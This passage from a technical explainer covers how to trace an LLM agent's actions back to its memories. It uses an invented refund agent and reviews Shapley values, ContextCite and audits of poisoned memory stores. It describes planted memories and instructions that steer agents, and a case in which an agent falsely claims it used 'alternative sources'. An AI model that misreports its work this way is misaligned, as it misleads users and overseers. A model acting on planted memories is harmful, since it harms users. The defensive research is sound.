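Even if the engineer knew from many reruns that the rates were exactly 0.80 and 0.30, she couldn't be sure that this refund depended on M-087, because the agent sometimes issues refunds without it.

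Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the quantity she wants the probability of necessity. It is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. Let $p_1$ be the refund rate with the memory and $p_0$ the rate without it. The probability of necessity, $PN$, then lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

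With 0.80 and 0.30, the bounds are $0.50/0.80 = 62.5\%$ and $0.70/0.80 = 87.5\%$.

The lower bound follows from the same reasoning as the earlier example of 100 customers served twice in parallel. At these rates, the agent issues 80 refunds with M-087 and 30 without it. If the 30 customers refunded without the memory are all among the 80 refunded with it, the other 50 refunds needed the memory. The upper bound is below 100% this time because only 20 customers get no refund with the memory, so at least 10 of the 30 must be among the 80. At most 70 of the 80 refunds therefore needed the memory. More reruns can't narrow this range.

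The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The action has two possible values, refund or no refund. A refund of a different amount would need its own analysis.
- Whether a run includes the memory is unrelated to how that run would otherwise have gone. The engineer ensures this in her reruns by deciding which ones include it.
- The original decision happened under the same conditions as the reruns, with the same model and the same prompt.
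- There is a definite answer to what the agent would have done in that same run without the memory, although nobody can observe it.

If she also assumes that M-087 never prevents a refund that the agent would otherwise have issued, the answer is exactly 62.5%. This assumption is plausible but not certain, since reading about earlier refunds might occasionally lead the agent to check whether this parcel is really lost. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also narrows such bounds, using partial information about which variables affect which.

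The lower bound matters for legal responsibility. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubled the risk of harm. Doubling corresponds to a lower bound of 50%, so a higher ratio means that, more likely than not, the harm would not have occurred without the exposure. Here the ratio is $0.80/0.30 \approx 2.7$, which is above 2. But with only 20 runs each way, an approximate 95% interval for the lower bound runs from 24% to 81%. With the same observed rates, the engineer would need about 120 runs each way for the whole interval to be above 50%.

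### Selecting memories by their measured effect

Removal tests can also help an agent choose memories before it acts. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, presents a method called Causal Memory Intervention. For each candidate memory, the model answers the question with no memory, with that memory alone, and with an altered version of it. A scoring program compares each answer with the correct one, giving scores $s_{\text{no}}$, $s_{\text{with}}$ and $s_{\text{alt}}$. The method keeps a memory if

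$$s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{no}} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{alt}} \ge 0.$$

Srivastava tested it on 87 questions about long conversations, with a store of useful, irrelevant and deliberately harmful memories for each. The harmful ones were plausible but false. For example, some swapped two people or gave a wrong date.

| Method | Average score | Memories per question | Harmful memories chosen |
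|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Memory Intervention | 0.846 | 0.9 | 0 of 54 |
| Lessons written using the labels | 0.845 | 3 | 47 of 54 |
| Search by meaning | 0.839 | 3 | 53 of 54 |
| No memory | 0.429 | 0 | 0 of 54 |

The method did no better at answering than the lessons or the search, but it used far fewer memories and none of the harmful ones. However, its software used labels marking memories as harmful to filter them out, so this result doesn't show that measured effects alone would have excluded them. On average, adding a useful memory raised the score by 0.307, while an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.009 and a harmful one by 0.033. The harmful memories may have looked mild because the model rarely succeeded without memory, which left little room for them to lower the score.

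The second condition is also weaker than Srivastava describes. It is meant to keep only memories whose benefit survives small changes, but it rejects only memories that work better after the change. If altering a memory destroys its benefit, $s_{\text{alt}}$ falls, the difference is positive, and the memory passes.

Behnam and Wang object that the method needs the correct answer, which an agent doesn't have when it is choosing memories. An engineer investigating a past refund doesn't have this problem, because she can count how many reruns issue a refund without deciding what the right reply was. But she shouldn't test each memory alone, as the method does, because the model read M-087 together with two other memories, and memories can interact.

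*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison when the agent is deciding whether to store a memory. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant is about to record that the user is vegetarian. The method generates one future task where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where using it could be a mistake, such as choosing a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. It then compares the assistant's replies to each task with and without the memory.

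For each task, the method compares one reply with the memory and one without it, then asks a model whether the memory caused the difference. With only one reply of each kind, the model may attribute a chance difference to the memory. On 1,079 candidate memories, the method agreed with users' own decisions about what to store in 75.2% of cases, slightly more than the 72.2% from storing everything. When "store" and "don't store" decisions count equally, the method's agreement is 64.2%, compared with 50% for storing everything.

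### When a memory changes an action without guiding it

A removal test can show that a memory changed what an agent did, but the change may be useless. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) demonstrates this with robots. In one task, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty and the scene looks the same either way, so the robot has to rely on memory.

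They ran the same control program with each of the two possible memories at that moment, keeping the camera images and random numbers identical. They then checked whether the movement changed and whether the robot headed for the right tray.

| Task | Pairs where the movement changed | Correct choices | Pairs always correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a block | 64 of 64 | 72.9% | 20 of 64 |
| Swap two blocks | 24 of 24 | 50% | 0 of 24 |

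A pair counted as always correct only if the robot chose correctly with both memories and under every random seed tested. In the swapping task, changing the memory altered the arm's path every time, but the robot chose the same tray with either memory. Measuring only changes in movement would have suggested that memory mattered in every pair. The robot had also completed 19 of 20 ordinary runs of that task, so its success rate did not show that its choice of tray stayed the same when the memory changed.

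Memory had a much stronger effect in another experiment. While a robot was returning a block, the researchers replaced its history with one from a run where the block came from the other target. For each of two control programs, all 48 continuations headed for the target the block had come from in the replacement history. To check that the replacement procedure wasn't responsible, the researchers also removed and restored a robot's own history. The robots succeeded in 48 of 48 runs with one program and 47 of 48 with the other.

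The shop's engineer can copy that last check by passing M-087 through the same editing software, putting it back unchanged and confirming that the refund rate is still 0.80. If it isn't, something in her procedure is affecting the agent.

She should also follow the agent long enough for the memory's effect to appear. When Zhang, Xiang and Chen replaced a history early in a run, the robots' first movements didn't clearly point to either target, but every robot later committed to the target in its new history. The shop's agent might likewise ask for an order number first and issue the refund two messages later, so comparing only the first replies could miss the effect of M-087 completely.

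Finally, she has to decide what counts as a different action. Removing M-087 will probably change the wording of almost every reply, so she should count refunds and amounts. To find out whether M-087 guides the agent well, she also needs a case where a refund is right. Suppose she reruns the decision for a second customer, whose parcel the courier has confirmed as lost, and gets these invented rates:

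| | Parcel late | Parcel lost |
|---|---|---|
| With M-087 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Without M-087 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

M-087 raises the refund rate by 0.50 in both the late-parcel and lost-parcel cases, but doesn't help the agent tell them apart. Deleting it would prevent many needless refunds but would also deny many justified ones. A better repair is to add to M-087 that the courier had lost both parcels, then rerun both cases to see whether the rate falls for late parcels and stays high for lost ones.

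## What if several memories push towards the same action?

Removing M-087 cut the refund rate in the last example because no other memory in the prompt had the same effect. But a store can easily hold several memories with the same effect. If the agent writes a new record whenever a refund earns five stars, a search that finds one such record will often find another. The engineer can then remove each one separately, see no change in the refund rate, and wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

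### Two pairs of memories

Here are two invented examples in which an agent refunds a late parcel. In the first, the prompt contains M-087 and also M-093, which records another late parcel that ended in a refund and five stars. Either record alone makes a refund likely, so the pair is redundant. In the second, the prompt contains M-410, a note that refunded customers nearly always give five stars, and M-415, a note that the shop wants more five-star ratings this month. Neither note is a reason for a refund without the other, so the pair is jointly necessary.

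| Memories in the prompt | Refund probability, redundant pair | Refund probability, jointly necessary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only one | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A memory's leave-one-out score is how much the probability of an action drops when we remove only that memory. Suppose the probability is 0.8 with all the memories present. Removing one redundant memory leaves it at 0.8, so each redundant memory scores $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. Removing one jointly necessary memory lowers it to 0.1, so each jointly necessary memory scores $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$.

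In both cases the two memories together raise the refund probability by 0.7, but their scores add up to 0 for the redundant pair and 1.4 for the jointly necessary pair. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same problem with two steps that cause a failure only together. Each step appears fully responsible if the other stays bad, but almost irrelevant if the agent redoes the other.

### Dividing the credit

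The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It is a memory's average added effect over all the orders in which one could introduce the memories. Let $v(S)$ be the refund probability when the prompt contains the set of memories $S$. For $n$ memories, the Shapley value of memory $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ orders and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of memories that come before $i$ in that order. With two memories there are only two orders:

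| Position of the memory | Added effect, redundant pair | Added effect, jointly necessary pair |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Second | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two memories in each pair have the same value, so their values add up to 0.7. With any number of memories, the values add up to the difference between having all the memories and having none, because the added effects sum to that difference in every order. Lloyd Shapley introduced this way of assigning values in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. He showed that it is the only rule with this property that also treats interchangeable members alike, gives nothing to a member that never changes the result, and, when two outcomes are added together, gives each member the sum of its values for the two. *MemLens* (2026) applies the rule to agents' memories and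 uses a language model to rate how useful each set of memories is.

However, a value of 0.35 doesn't tell the engineer which kind of pair she has, and the two kinds need different repairs. She has to delete both redundant memories to stop the refunds, but only one of the jointly necessary ones. To tell them apart, she can calculate how far the pair's effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects:

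$$v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

This gives $0.8 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0.1 = -0.7$ for the redundant pair and $0.8 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7$ for the jointly necessary pair. A negative number means the effects overlap, and a positive number means the memories strengthen each other.

A memory's Shapley value also shrinks as copies of it accumulate. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that if any one of $r$ interchangeable memories is enough to do the full harm, each receives $1/r$ of the blame. If the shop's store had seven records like M-087 and all seven reached the prompt, each would have a value of 0.1. An unrelated memory that raised the refund probability by 0.15 would rank above each of them, although together they account for 0.7.

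### Removing memories in groups

Group removal takes out several memories at once. For the redundant pair, it lowers the refund probability from 0.8 to 0.1, revealing the effect that single removals missed. But an engineer who doesn't know which memories to group may have to try all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ memories.

| Memories in the prompt | Subsets | Runs, at 50 per subset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,600 |
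| 10 | 1,024 | 51,200 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 52 million |

Testing only pairs takes far fewer runs. Twenty memories form 190 pairs, which need 9,500 runs. But if the prompt contains three copies of the same record, removing any two leaves the third, and the refund rate doesn't change.

The engineer can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders instead. For each order, she starts with no memories, adds them one at a time and runs the decision once at each stage. About 1,340 random orders are enough to have 95% confidence that the estimates for 20 memories are all within 0.1 of the true values, according to a standard bound that Yang and colleagues also use. That takes about 28,000 runs. The bound allows for the worst case, so fewer runs may be enough, but the number is still large for one refund decision.

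Yang and colleagues tested this approach on 745 cases built from 368 questions about long conversations. In each case, they added one or two false memories to a prompt from which the agent, Kimi-k2.6, had answered correctly. Their method estimates Shapley values from 16 random orders. It hides the most harmful memory, then the two most harmful, and so on, and keeps the smallest set whose removal helps most and restores the right answer.

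With a single false memory, choosing by leave-one-out scores restored the right answer in 87.2% of cases, and choosing by Shapley values did so in 89.6%. With two redundant false memories, the rates were 6.3% and 68.4%. For the 85 pairs that caused harm only in combination, the Shapley method succeeded in 91.8% of cases. Judging by the overall totals, leave-one-out did about as well on these pairs, which makes sense because removing either memory is enough to prevent the harm.

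Yang and colleagues kept a redundant pair only if the agent failed with either memory alone, so single removals were almost certain to miss it. The 6.3% therefore shouldn't be read as leave-one-out's success rate on ordinary redundant memories. The result confirms that the arithmetic applies to a real model, but it doesn't show how often agents retrieve such pairs. The Shapley method also selected an average of 0.6 harmless memories per case. ContextCite, which fits a simple formula to a sample of removals, restored the right answer almost as often overall as the Shapley method (81.5% against 82.3%).

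The method hides memories for one question and leaves the memory store unchanged. This is safer than deleting a memory that harms one answer but helps with others. The shop could use it to stop a doubtful refund while the engineer investigates.

### Why past logs can't replace the reruns

The shop has a log of thousands of conversations that shows which memories reached each prompt and whether a refund followed. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that the shop can't calculate Shapley values from this log alone if every prompt contained the same number of memories.

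The simplest version of the argument assumes the effects of memories add up. Suppose every prompt contained three memories, and the engineer has found values that fit the log. If she adds 0.05 to every memory's value and subtracts 0.15 from the baseline (the refund rate without memories), the predicted refund rate for every prompt stays the same. She therefore can't tell from the log whether M-087 adds 0.35 or 0.40, and collecting more conversations with three memories each won't help. Behnam shows that the same is true when memories interact.

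Even varying the prompt size may not separate the effects of near-duplicate memories such as M-087 and M-093. If the search always returns them together, the log can at best show their combined value. Behnam examined 55 configurations of 14 sets of memory tests and could not determine the value of any single memory from the logs.

A shop can collect more informative logs by changing what it retrieves. On HotpotQA, varying the number of memories retrieved was enough to determine the values of only 0.1% of them. The share rose to 79.7% when Behnam also filled part of each prompt with relevant memories that the search had rarely retrieved. This lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on HotpotQA but raised it by 2.7 points on LoCoMo. The resulting values are averages over many questions, so they would help the shop decide which memories to keep but wouldn't explain one customer's refund.

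### Which memory caused the refund?

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. The usual legal test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the test's weakness with a forest fire, in which an arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree. Both events pass the test if the forest burns only when both happen, but if either is enough, neither passes and the fire seems to have no cause.

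Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a solution in 2001. Roughly, something is a cause if the outcome depends on it after a suitable change to the other circumstances. In the version where either the match or the lightning is enough to start the fire, the fire would depend on the lightning if the arsonist had dropped no match, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match. This definition would count both M-087 and M-093 as causes of the refund, but it would also count both M-410 and M-415 as causes, so, like the Shapley value, it doesn't separate the two kinds of pair.

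Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause lets one hold other circumstances fixed only as they actually were. Since the arsonist did drop a match, the fire would have happened without the lightning, so neither the match nor the lightning is a cause alone. Together they are a cause, and each is part of it. In the shop example, M-087 and M-093 together caused the refund, while M-410 and M-415 were each a cause individually. Halpern doesn't claim that this definition is the only right one, and writes that the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

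*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility, $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things one would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. M-087 and M-093 each get 1/2, because one would have to remove the other record first, while M-410 and M-415 each get 1. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees needn't add up to a fixed total.

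These definitions treat each case as fully determined, but the agent's refunds also depend on chance. If neither memory in a pair ever prevents a refund, one in eight of the refunds issued with both memories would also have been issued without either. The rest needed at least one of M-087 and M-093 in the redundant case, and both M-410 and M-415 in the jointly necessary case.

Timing can also matter. In another of Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed, so the bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, but most people would call only Suzy's throw the cause. Similarly, the shop's agent might retrieve M-087, promise the customer a refund, and only then retrieve M-093. The times in the log would show that M-093 came too late to affect the promise. If both records arrived in the same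 prompt, the log would not show which came first.

### Auditing a poisoned store

Redundancy is a serious problem when an attacker has planted the memories, because they can plant several that have the same effect. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding planted memories after an agent has done something harmful. The method combines a replay score with a check for contradictions.

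The replay score is a leave-one-out score for harm. For a query $q$ that led to a harmful output $y$, the score of memory $m$ is

$$\text{replay}(m) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-m}).$$

Here $y_{-m}$ is the agent's output after the auditor removes $m$ and reruns the query, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The method adds up each memory's scores over all harmful events.

For the contradiction check, the software builds a graph of the whole store, linking memories with related meanings. A language model trained to recognise contradictions then compares linked memories. A memory's score is

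$$\text{anomaly}(m_i) = \sum_{j} w(m_i, m_j)\,\text{sim}(m_i, m_j),$$

where the sum covers its neighbours in the graph, $w$ measures how strongly two memories contradict each other, and $\text{sim}$ measures how close they are in meaning. A memory scores highly if it contradicts many others on the same subject. The method puts both scores on a common scale and combines them:

$$\text{suspicion}(m) = \alpha\,\text{replay}(m) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{anomaly}(m).$$

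The auditor chooses the weight $\alpha$, which was 0.6 in the main experiments, and deletes the memories with the highest suspicion scores.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, planted memories made the agent answer certain multiple-choice questions wrongly. In the other, they made it buy a product of the attacker's choice from a simulated online shop. The planted memories made up 20% of the memory store in the question task and 15% in the shopping task. The table shows how often the attack succeeded before the audit and after each kind of deletion, averaged over ten runs.

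| Task and model | Before | Most often retrieved | Replay alone | Contradictions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 52% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 73% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 69.2% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 77.2% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
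| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 66.2% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

Deleting the most often retrieved memories barely helped on the questions, which is further evidence that retrieval counts are a poor guide to influence. Deleting the same number of memories at random also left the attack about as successful as before, so the method didn't work merely by making the store smaller.

The method stopped working when the share of planted memories rose a little further.

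| Task | Planted share of the store | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% or 10% |
| Questions | 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Questions | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 86.7% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Shopping | 63% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |

The paper gives two results for DeepSeek on questions at 20%: 10% in the main comparison and 0% in the test of different shares. It doesn't explain the difference.

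Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to planted memories that support one another. The redundant pair fits this explanation, since removing one planted memory has no effect if another produces the same output. The contradiction check has a similar weakness. Suppose the shop's store has five records that encourage refunds for late parcels, and one rule, M-305, against such refunds. M-305 contradicts all five records, and each of them contradicts only M-305. If all the contradictions and similarities are equally strong, M-305 gets the highest anomaly score, and the audit may delete the one memory that could have prevented the refund.

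Another, simpler explanation for the collapse could be that the audit deleted too few memories. Tan and colleagues don't report how many they deleted at each level, or how many of those were planted. Removing the planted memories in groups would have helped to distinguish between the explanations.

The results also depend on the choice of weight. With GPT-4o on the questions, the attack succeeded 34% of the time after an audit with $\alpha = 0.4$, 0% with 0.6 and 29% with 0.8. No other weight brought the success rate to zero for any model on either task. An auditor facing a new attack wouldn't know the best weight beforehand, and Tan and colleagues don't describe choosing 0.6 on separate data. Both tasks also used the same kind of attack, and the harm score $h$ detected exactly what the attacker wanted, such as the purchase of one particular product. An auditor investigating odd refunds would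 have to decide what counts as harmful without that knowledge. Replay and contradiction checks can therefore work well together, but these results don't establish that the combination would clean up a different agent's store.

### What a successful deletion proves

If deleting a set of memories stops the harmful behaviour, and deleting the same number of random ones doesn't, the behaviour probably depended on something in that set. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants to stop the behaviour, provided the agent still does its other work properly. Tan and colleagues warn that an audit can remove useful memories, but they measured success only on the attacked tasks.

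The deletion doesn't prove that every deleted memory contributed, because some may have had no effect. It also doesn't show that the remaining memories are harmless. The refund needed both M-410 and M-415, so deleting M-410 would stop it, but M-415 would stay in the store and could have the same effect with another record like M-410.

Deleting a memory can fix the problem even if that memory did nothing to cause it. If the engineer deletes M-212 (the advice on finding a tracking link) from the store, M-305 moves into the prompt, as it did when she deleted M-087. M-305 may then stop the refund, and she might wrongly blame M-212. Tan and colleagues reran the search after each removal in the shopping task, so their replay scores could include such effects.

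The evidence is stronger when researchers know which memories were planted. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing only the designated planted memories cut harmful behaviour to below 3% at every difficulty level. The result also held when the researchers deleted those memories from the store and repeated the search. All other stored memories stayed in place, so the planted ones must have been responsible as a group, but this test doesn't show what each contributed.

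The same problem arises when researchers repair a failed run by changing its steps. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DoVer* that several changes could each repair the same run, and argue that it often makes no sense to blame a single step. They reviewed 29 failures that people had already labelled and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several attempts at the task, and each attempt could contain its own decisive mistake.

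*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) calls a step responsible if at least one of three proposed replacements turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but for 354 of these a model predicted the success and nobody reran the task. If the same rule were applied to deleting one memory at a time, M-410 and M-415 would each count as responsible for the refund, but neither M-087 nor M-093 would.

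An engineer who has stopped the refunds by deleting ten memories can learn more by putting them back. She can restore each memory alone, then restore all the others without it. With the invented probabilities from before, the results would be:

| Role of the memory | Refund probability when she restores it alone | Refund probability when she restores all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Only cause | 0.8 | 0.1 |
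| One of a redundant pair | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| One of a jointly necessary pair | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bystander | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With ten memories, this takes 20 tests and two baselines, or 1,100 runs at 50 each. Testing every subset would take 51,200 runs. The shortcut fails for more complicated patterns. If M-410 and M-415 together are enough for a refund, and so is a separate pair, none of the four memories appears to have an effect in either test. Restoring random groups of memories can reveal such patterns, but each extra group needs its own runs.

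## Can influence be scored without rerunning the task?

Restoring ten memories in turn takes 1,100 runs because each run produces only one sampled reply. But a language model can also compute the probability of an existing reply. The engineer can take the refund from the log, edit the prompt that came before it, and have the model compute how probable the same refund would have been. This takes one pass through the model for each edited prompt, and the agent doesn't act again.

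### Scoring the recorded action

An action's probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(a \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

The model reads the prompt $c$ and the recorded action $a$ together, and a single pass gives every term. A memory's score is the action's log-probability with the memory minus its log-probability without it. If removing M-087 lowers the refund probability from 0.80 to 0.30, the memory's score is $\log 0.80 - \log 0.30 \approx 0.98$. For a prompt with 20 memories, the engineer needs 21 passes instead of the 1,050 runs in the earlier estimate, and her result has no sampling error.

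However, the score applies to the exact words of the reply, and a memory can change the wording without changing the decision. Suppose the agent has two ways to announce a refund:

| | "Here's a full refund" | "I've sent your money back" | Any refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| With M-087 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Without M-087 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If the log contains the first wording, M-087 scores $\log(0.40/0.10) \approx 1.39$, although it has no effect on whether the customer gets a refund.

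The engineer can reduce this problem by scoring only the command that issues the refund, since that command has little room for variation. But she must also decide how to handle anything the agent wrote before it. Suppose the agent wrote, "Past refunds earned five stars, so I'll issue one." If she leaves that sentence in the prompt, the command is almost certain with or without M-087. The memory then scores close to zero, even if it was the reason the agent wrote the sentence.

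The score also doesn't show what the agent would have done instead. A lower probability for a $10 refund could mean that the agent would have sent a tracking link or refunded $40. To find out, she has to let it generate new replies.

### ContextCite: random omissions and a linear formula

Cheap scoring doesn't solve the problem of redundant memories, since removing either one still leaves the other. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, presented a method that leaves out many pieces of text at once. It divides the text into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and works as follows:

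1. Choose a random set of sources to keep, giving each an even chance. Write $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ stays and $v_i = 0$ if it goes.
2. Compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original response given only the sources that stay.
3. Repeat this for a number of random sets, such as 32.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the response:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d.$$

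5. Use each coefficient $w_i$ as the score of source $i$.

The formula predicts log-odds because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a sum of coefficients can take any value. When there are more sources than omissions, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, which penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. This works well if only a few sources matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true for news summaries and answers to questions. They counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the response's probability by a factor of at least two.

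In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Using 32 random omissions, the method found two sentences that were mainly responsible for the answer. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so the linear formula predicted the model's behaviour well.

The two invented pairs of memories from the previous section do not add up so neatly. For the redundant pair, the refund probability is 0.8 with either memory or both and 0.1 with neither. The corresponding log-odds are 1.39 and −2.20. If all four combinations appear equally often and there is no penalty, a memory's coefficient is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it:

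| | Average with the memory | Average without it | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 1.39 | −0.41 | 1.79 |
| Jointly necessary pair | −0.41 | −2.20 | 1.79 |

ContextCite therefore gives credit to redundant memories that leave-one-out misses, which helps explain why it came close to the Shapley method in the tests with planted false memories. But the coefficients are the same for both pairs, so they don't show whether the engineer has to delete one memory or two.

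### The original tests

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news stories to summarise. They measured how far the log-probability of a statement fell after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also measured how accurately the scores ranked new random omissions by their effect.

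ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and similarity of meaning with only 32 omissions. Both measures compare the scores with the model's own behaviour, so they test influence more directly than a comparison with human opinion would. The second measure somewhat favours ContextCite, because the method fits its formula to random omissions.

The scores also helped detect errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama-3-8B the sentences that ContextCite scored as most influential on its answer and asked whether they justified it. The model was better at recognising its own wrong answers this way than when it reread the whole text. The test therefore checks support as well as influence. The shop could do the same by scoring the memories behind a refund and giving the top few to a judge.

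Another test used text containing planted instructions that took over the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time. Such an instruction is easy to find because it changes the response so much. A planted memory that looks like an ordinary customer record, with several copies in the store, would be harder to find.

These results come from small models released in 2024, answering from documents. ContextCite can also score one statement within a longer response, but it then keeps everything the model wrote before that statement unchanged. In an agent's run, this can hide a memory's effect, as described for the refund command.

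### Cheaper approximations

Leave-one-out needs a pass for every source, which takes a lot of compute for long runs. AttriBoT reduces the compute by estimating the scores with a smaller model. TracLLM reduces the number of passes by scoring large blocks of text, discarding the unimportant ones and dividing the rest into smaller blocks. In the simplest case, with one responsible sentence among 1,024, halving the text repeatedly takes ten rounds and about 20 passes. But if such a search scores each block by removing it, it can miss both memories when two redundant ones are in different blocks.

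*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), by Cohen-Wang and two co-authors, scores influence using the model's attention weights. The method uses the results of removals to learn how much each attention head should count, because a simple average would treat all heads as equally informative. It can then score new text without further removals.

### Revealing a run one step at a time

None of these methods makes use of the order of events in an agent's run. Qian and colleagues, whose paper supplied the late-parcel example, do so by revealing the run gradually. They divide it into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each of which is one observation or one action, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory, a thought or a tool's result. They keep the final action $a$ fixed and compute its log-probability as each component appears:

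$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The gain $g_i$ is how much component $i$ raises the log-probability of the action when the model first reads it. With invented numbers, the refund run might give:

| Component revealed | Refund probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | 0.10 | — |
| Retrieved memories | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| Agent's remark that customers like refunds | 0.95 | 0.17 |

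Here the memories get most of the credit because the model reads them before the agent's remark. If the engineer removed the memories from the complete run instead, the remark would remain and the refund might still be likely.

The gain identifies a component, which may contain several memories. Qian and colleagues therefore rank each sentence $s$ within the components that have high gains by the sum of its drop and hold, the tests of necessity and sufficiency that Chuang and colleagues applied to citations. Here the full text is $C_{\le i}$, everything up to and including the chosen component. Its log-probability term appears in both scores and cancels in the sum, leaving

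$$\text{drop}(s) + \text{hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s).$$

The sum therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence, much like the engineer's test of restoring a memory alone and then restoring all the others. The invented probabilities from that test give these scores:

| Role | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cause | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
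| One of a redundant pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of a jointly necessary pair | 2.08 | −2.08 | 0 |
| Bystander | 0 | −2.08 | −2.08 |

The drop alone can't distinguish a redundant sentence from a bystander. Adding the hold to the drop separates those two, but gives redundant and jointly necessary sentences the same score. Reporting the drop and the hold separately makes it possible to distinguish all four roles.

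This table assumes that the customer's message and the agent's instructions stay in the prompt when a sentence is tested alone, but the formula gives the model only the sentence. Few real prompts look like that, and a sentence may score well simply because it shares words with the action.

### Eight constructed runs

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced, and used the same model to score them. They designed seven of the cases and took the eighth from GAIA, a public set of questions for agents. Memory was central to three runs and tools to the other five. The agent behaved properly in four of the eight runs and questionably in the rest.

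In the spending case, the agent is a family's financial assistant that has been told to be extremely frugal. The user reports that they ignored its advice to look for something cheaper and bought an expensive gaming laptop, which then helped earn $800. When the user later asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the agent recommends it.

The user's report about the laptop had the highest gain of any component. Its top-ranked sentence was the one about earning $800, followed by the remark that buying good tools sometimes saves money. The agent's next response, in which it recalled the laptop and reconsidered its values, also scored highly. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent overgeneralised from one success. This is plausible, but they report no run in which the agent advises on the chair without the laptop story. The scores show that the story made this recommendation more likely under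 the model, but they don't measure how often the agent would have recommended the chair anyway.

In another case, the scores contradicted the agent's own account. The agent couldn't find a report the user had described, but it wrote a training manual anyway and said it had used "alternative sources". The scores pointed to the user's description, not to anything the agent had found.

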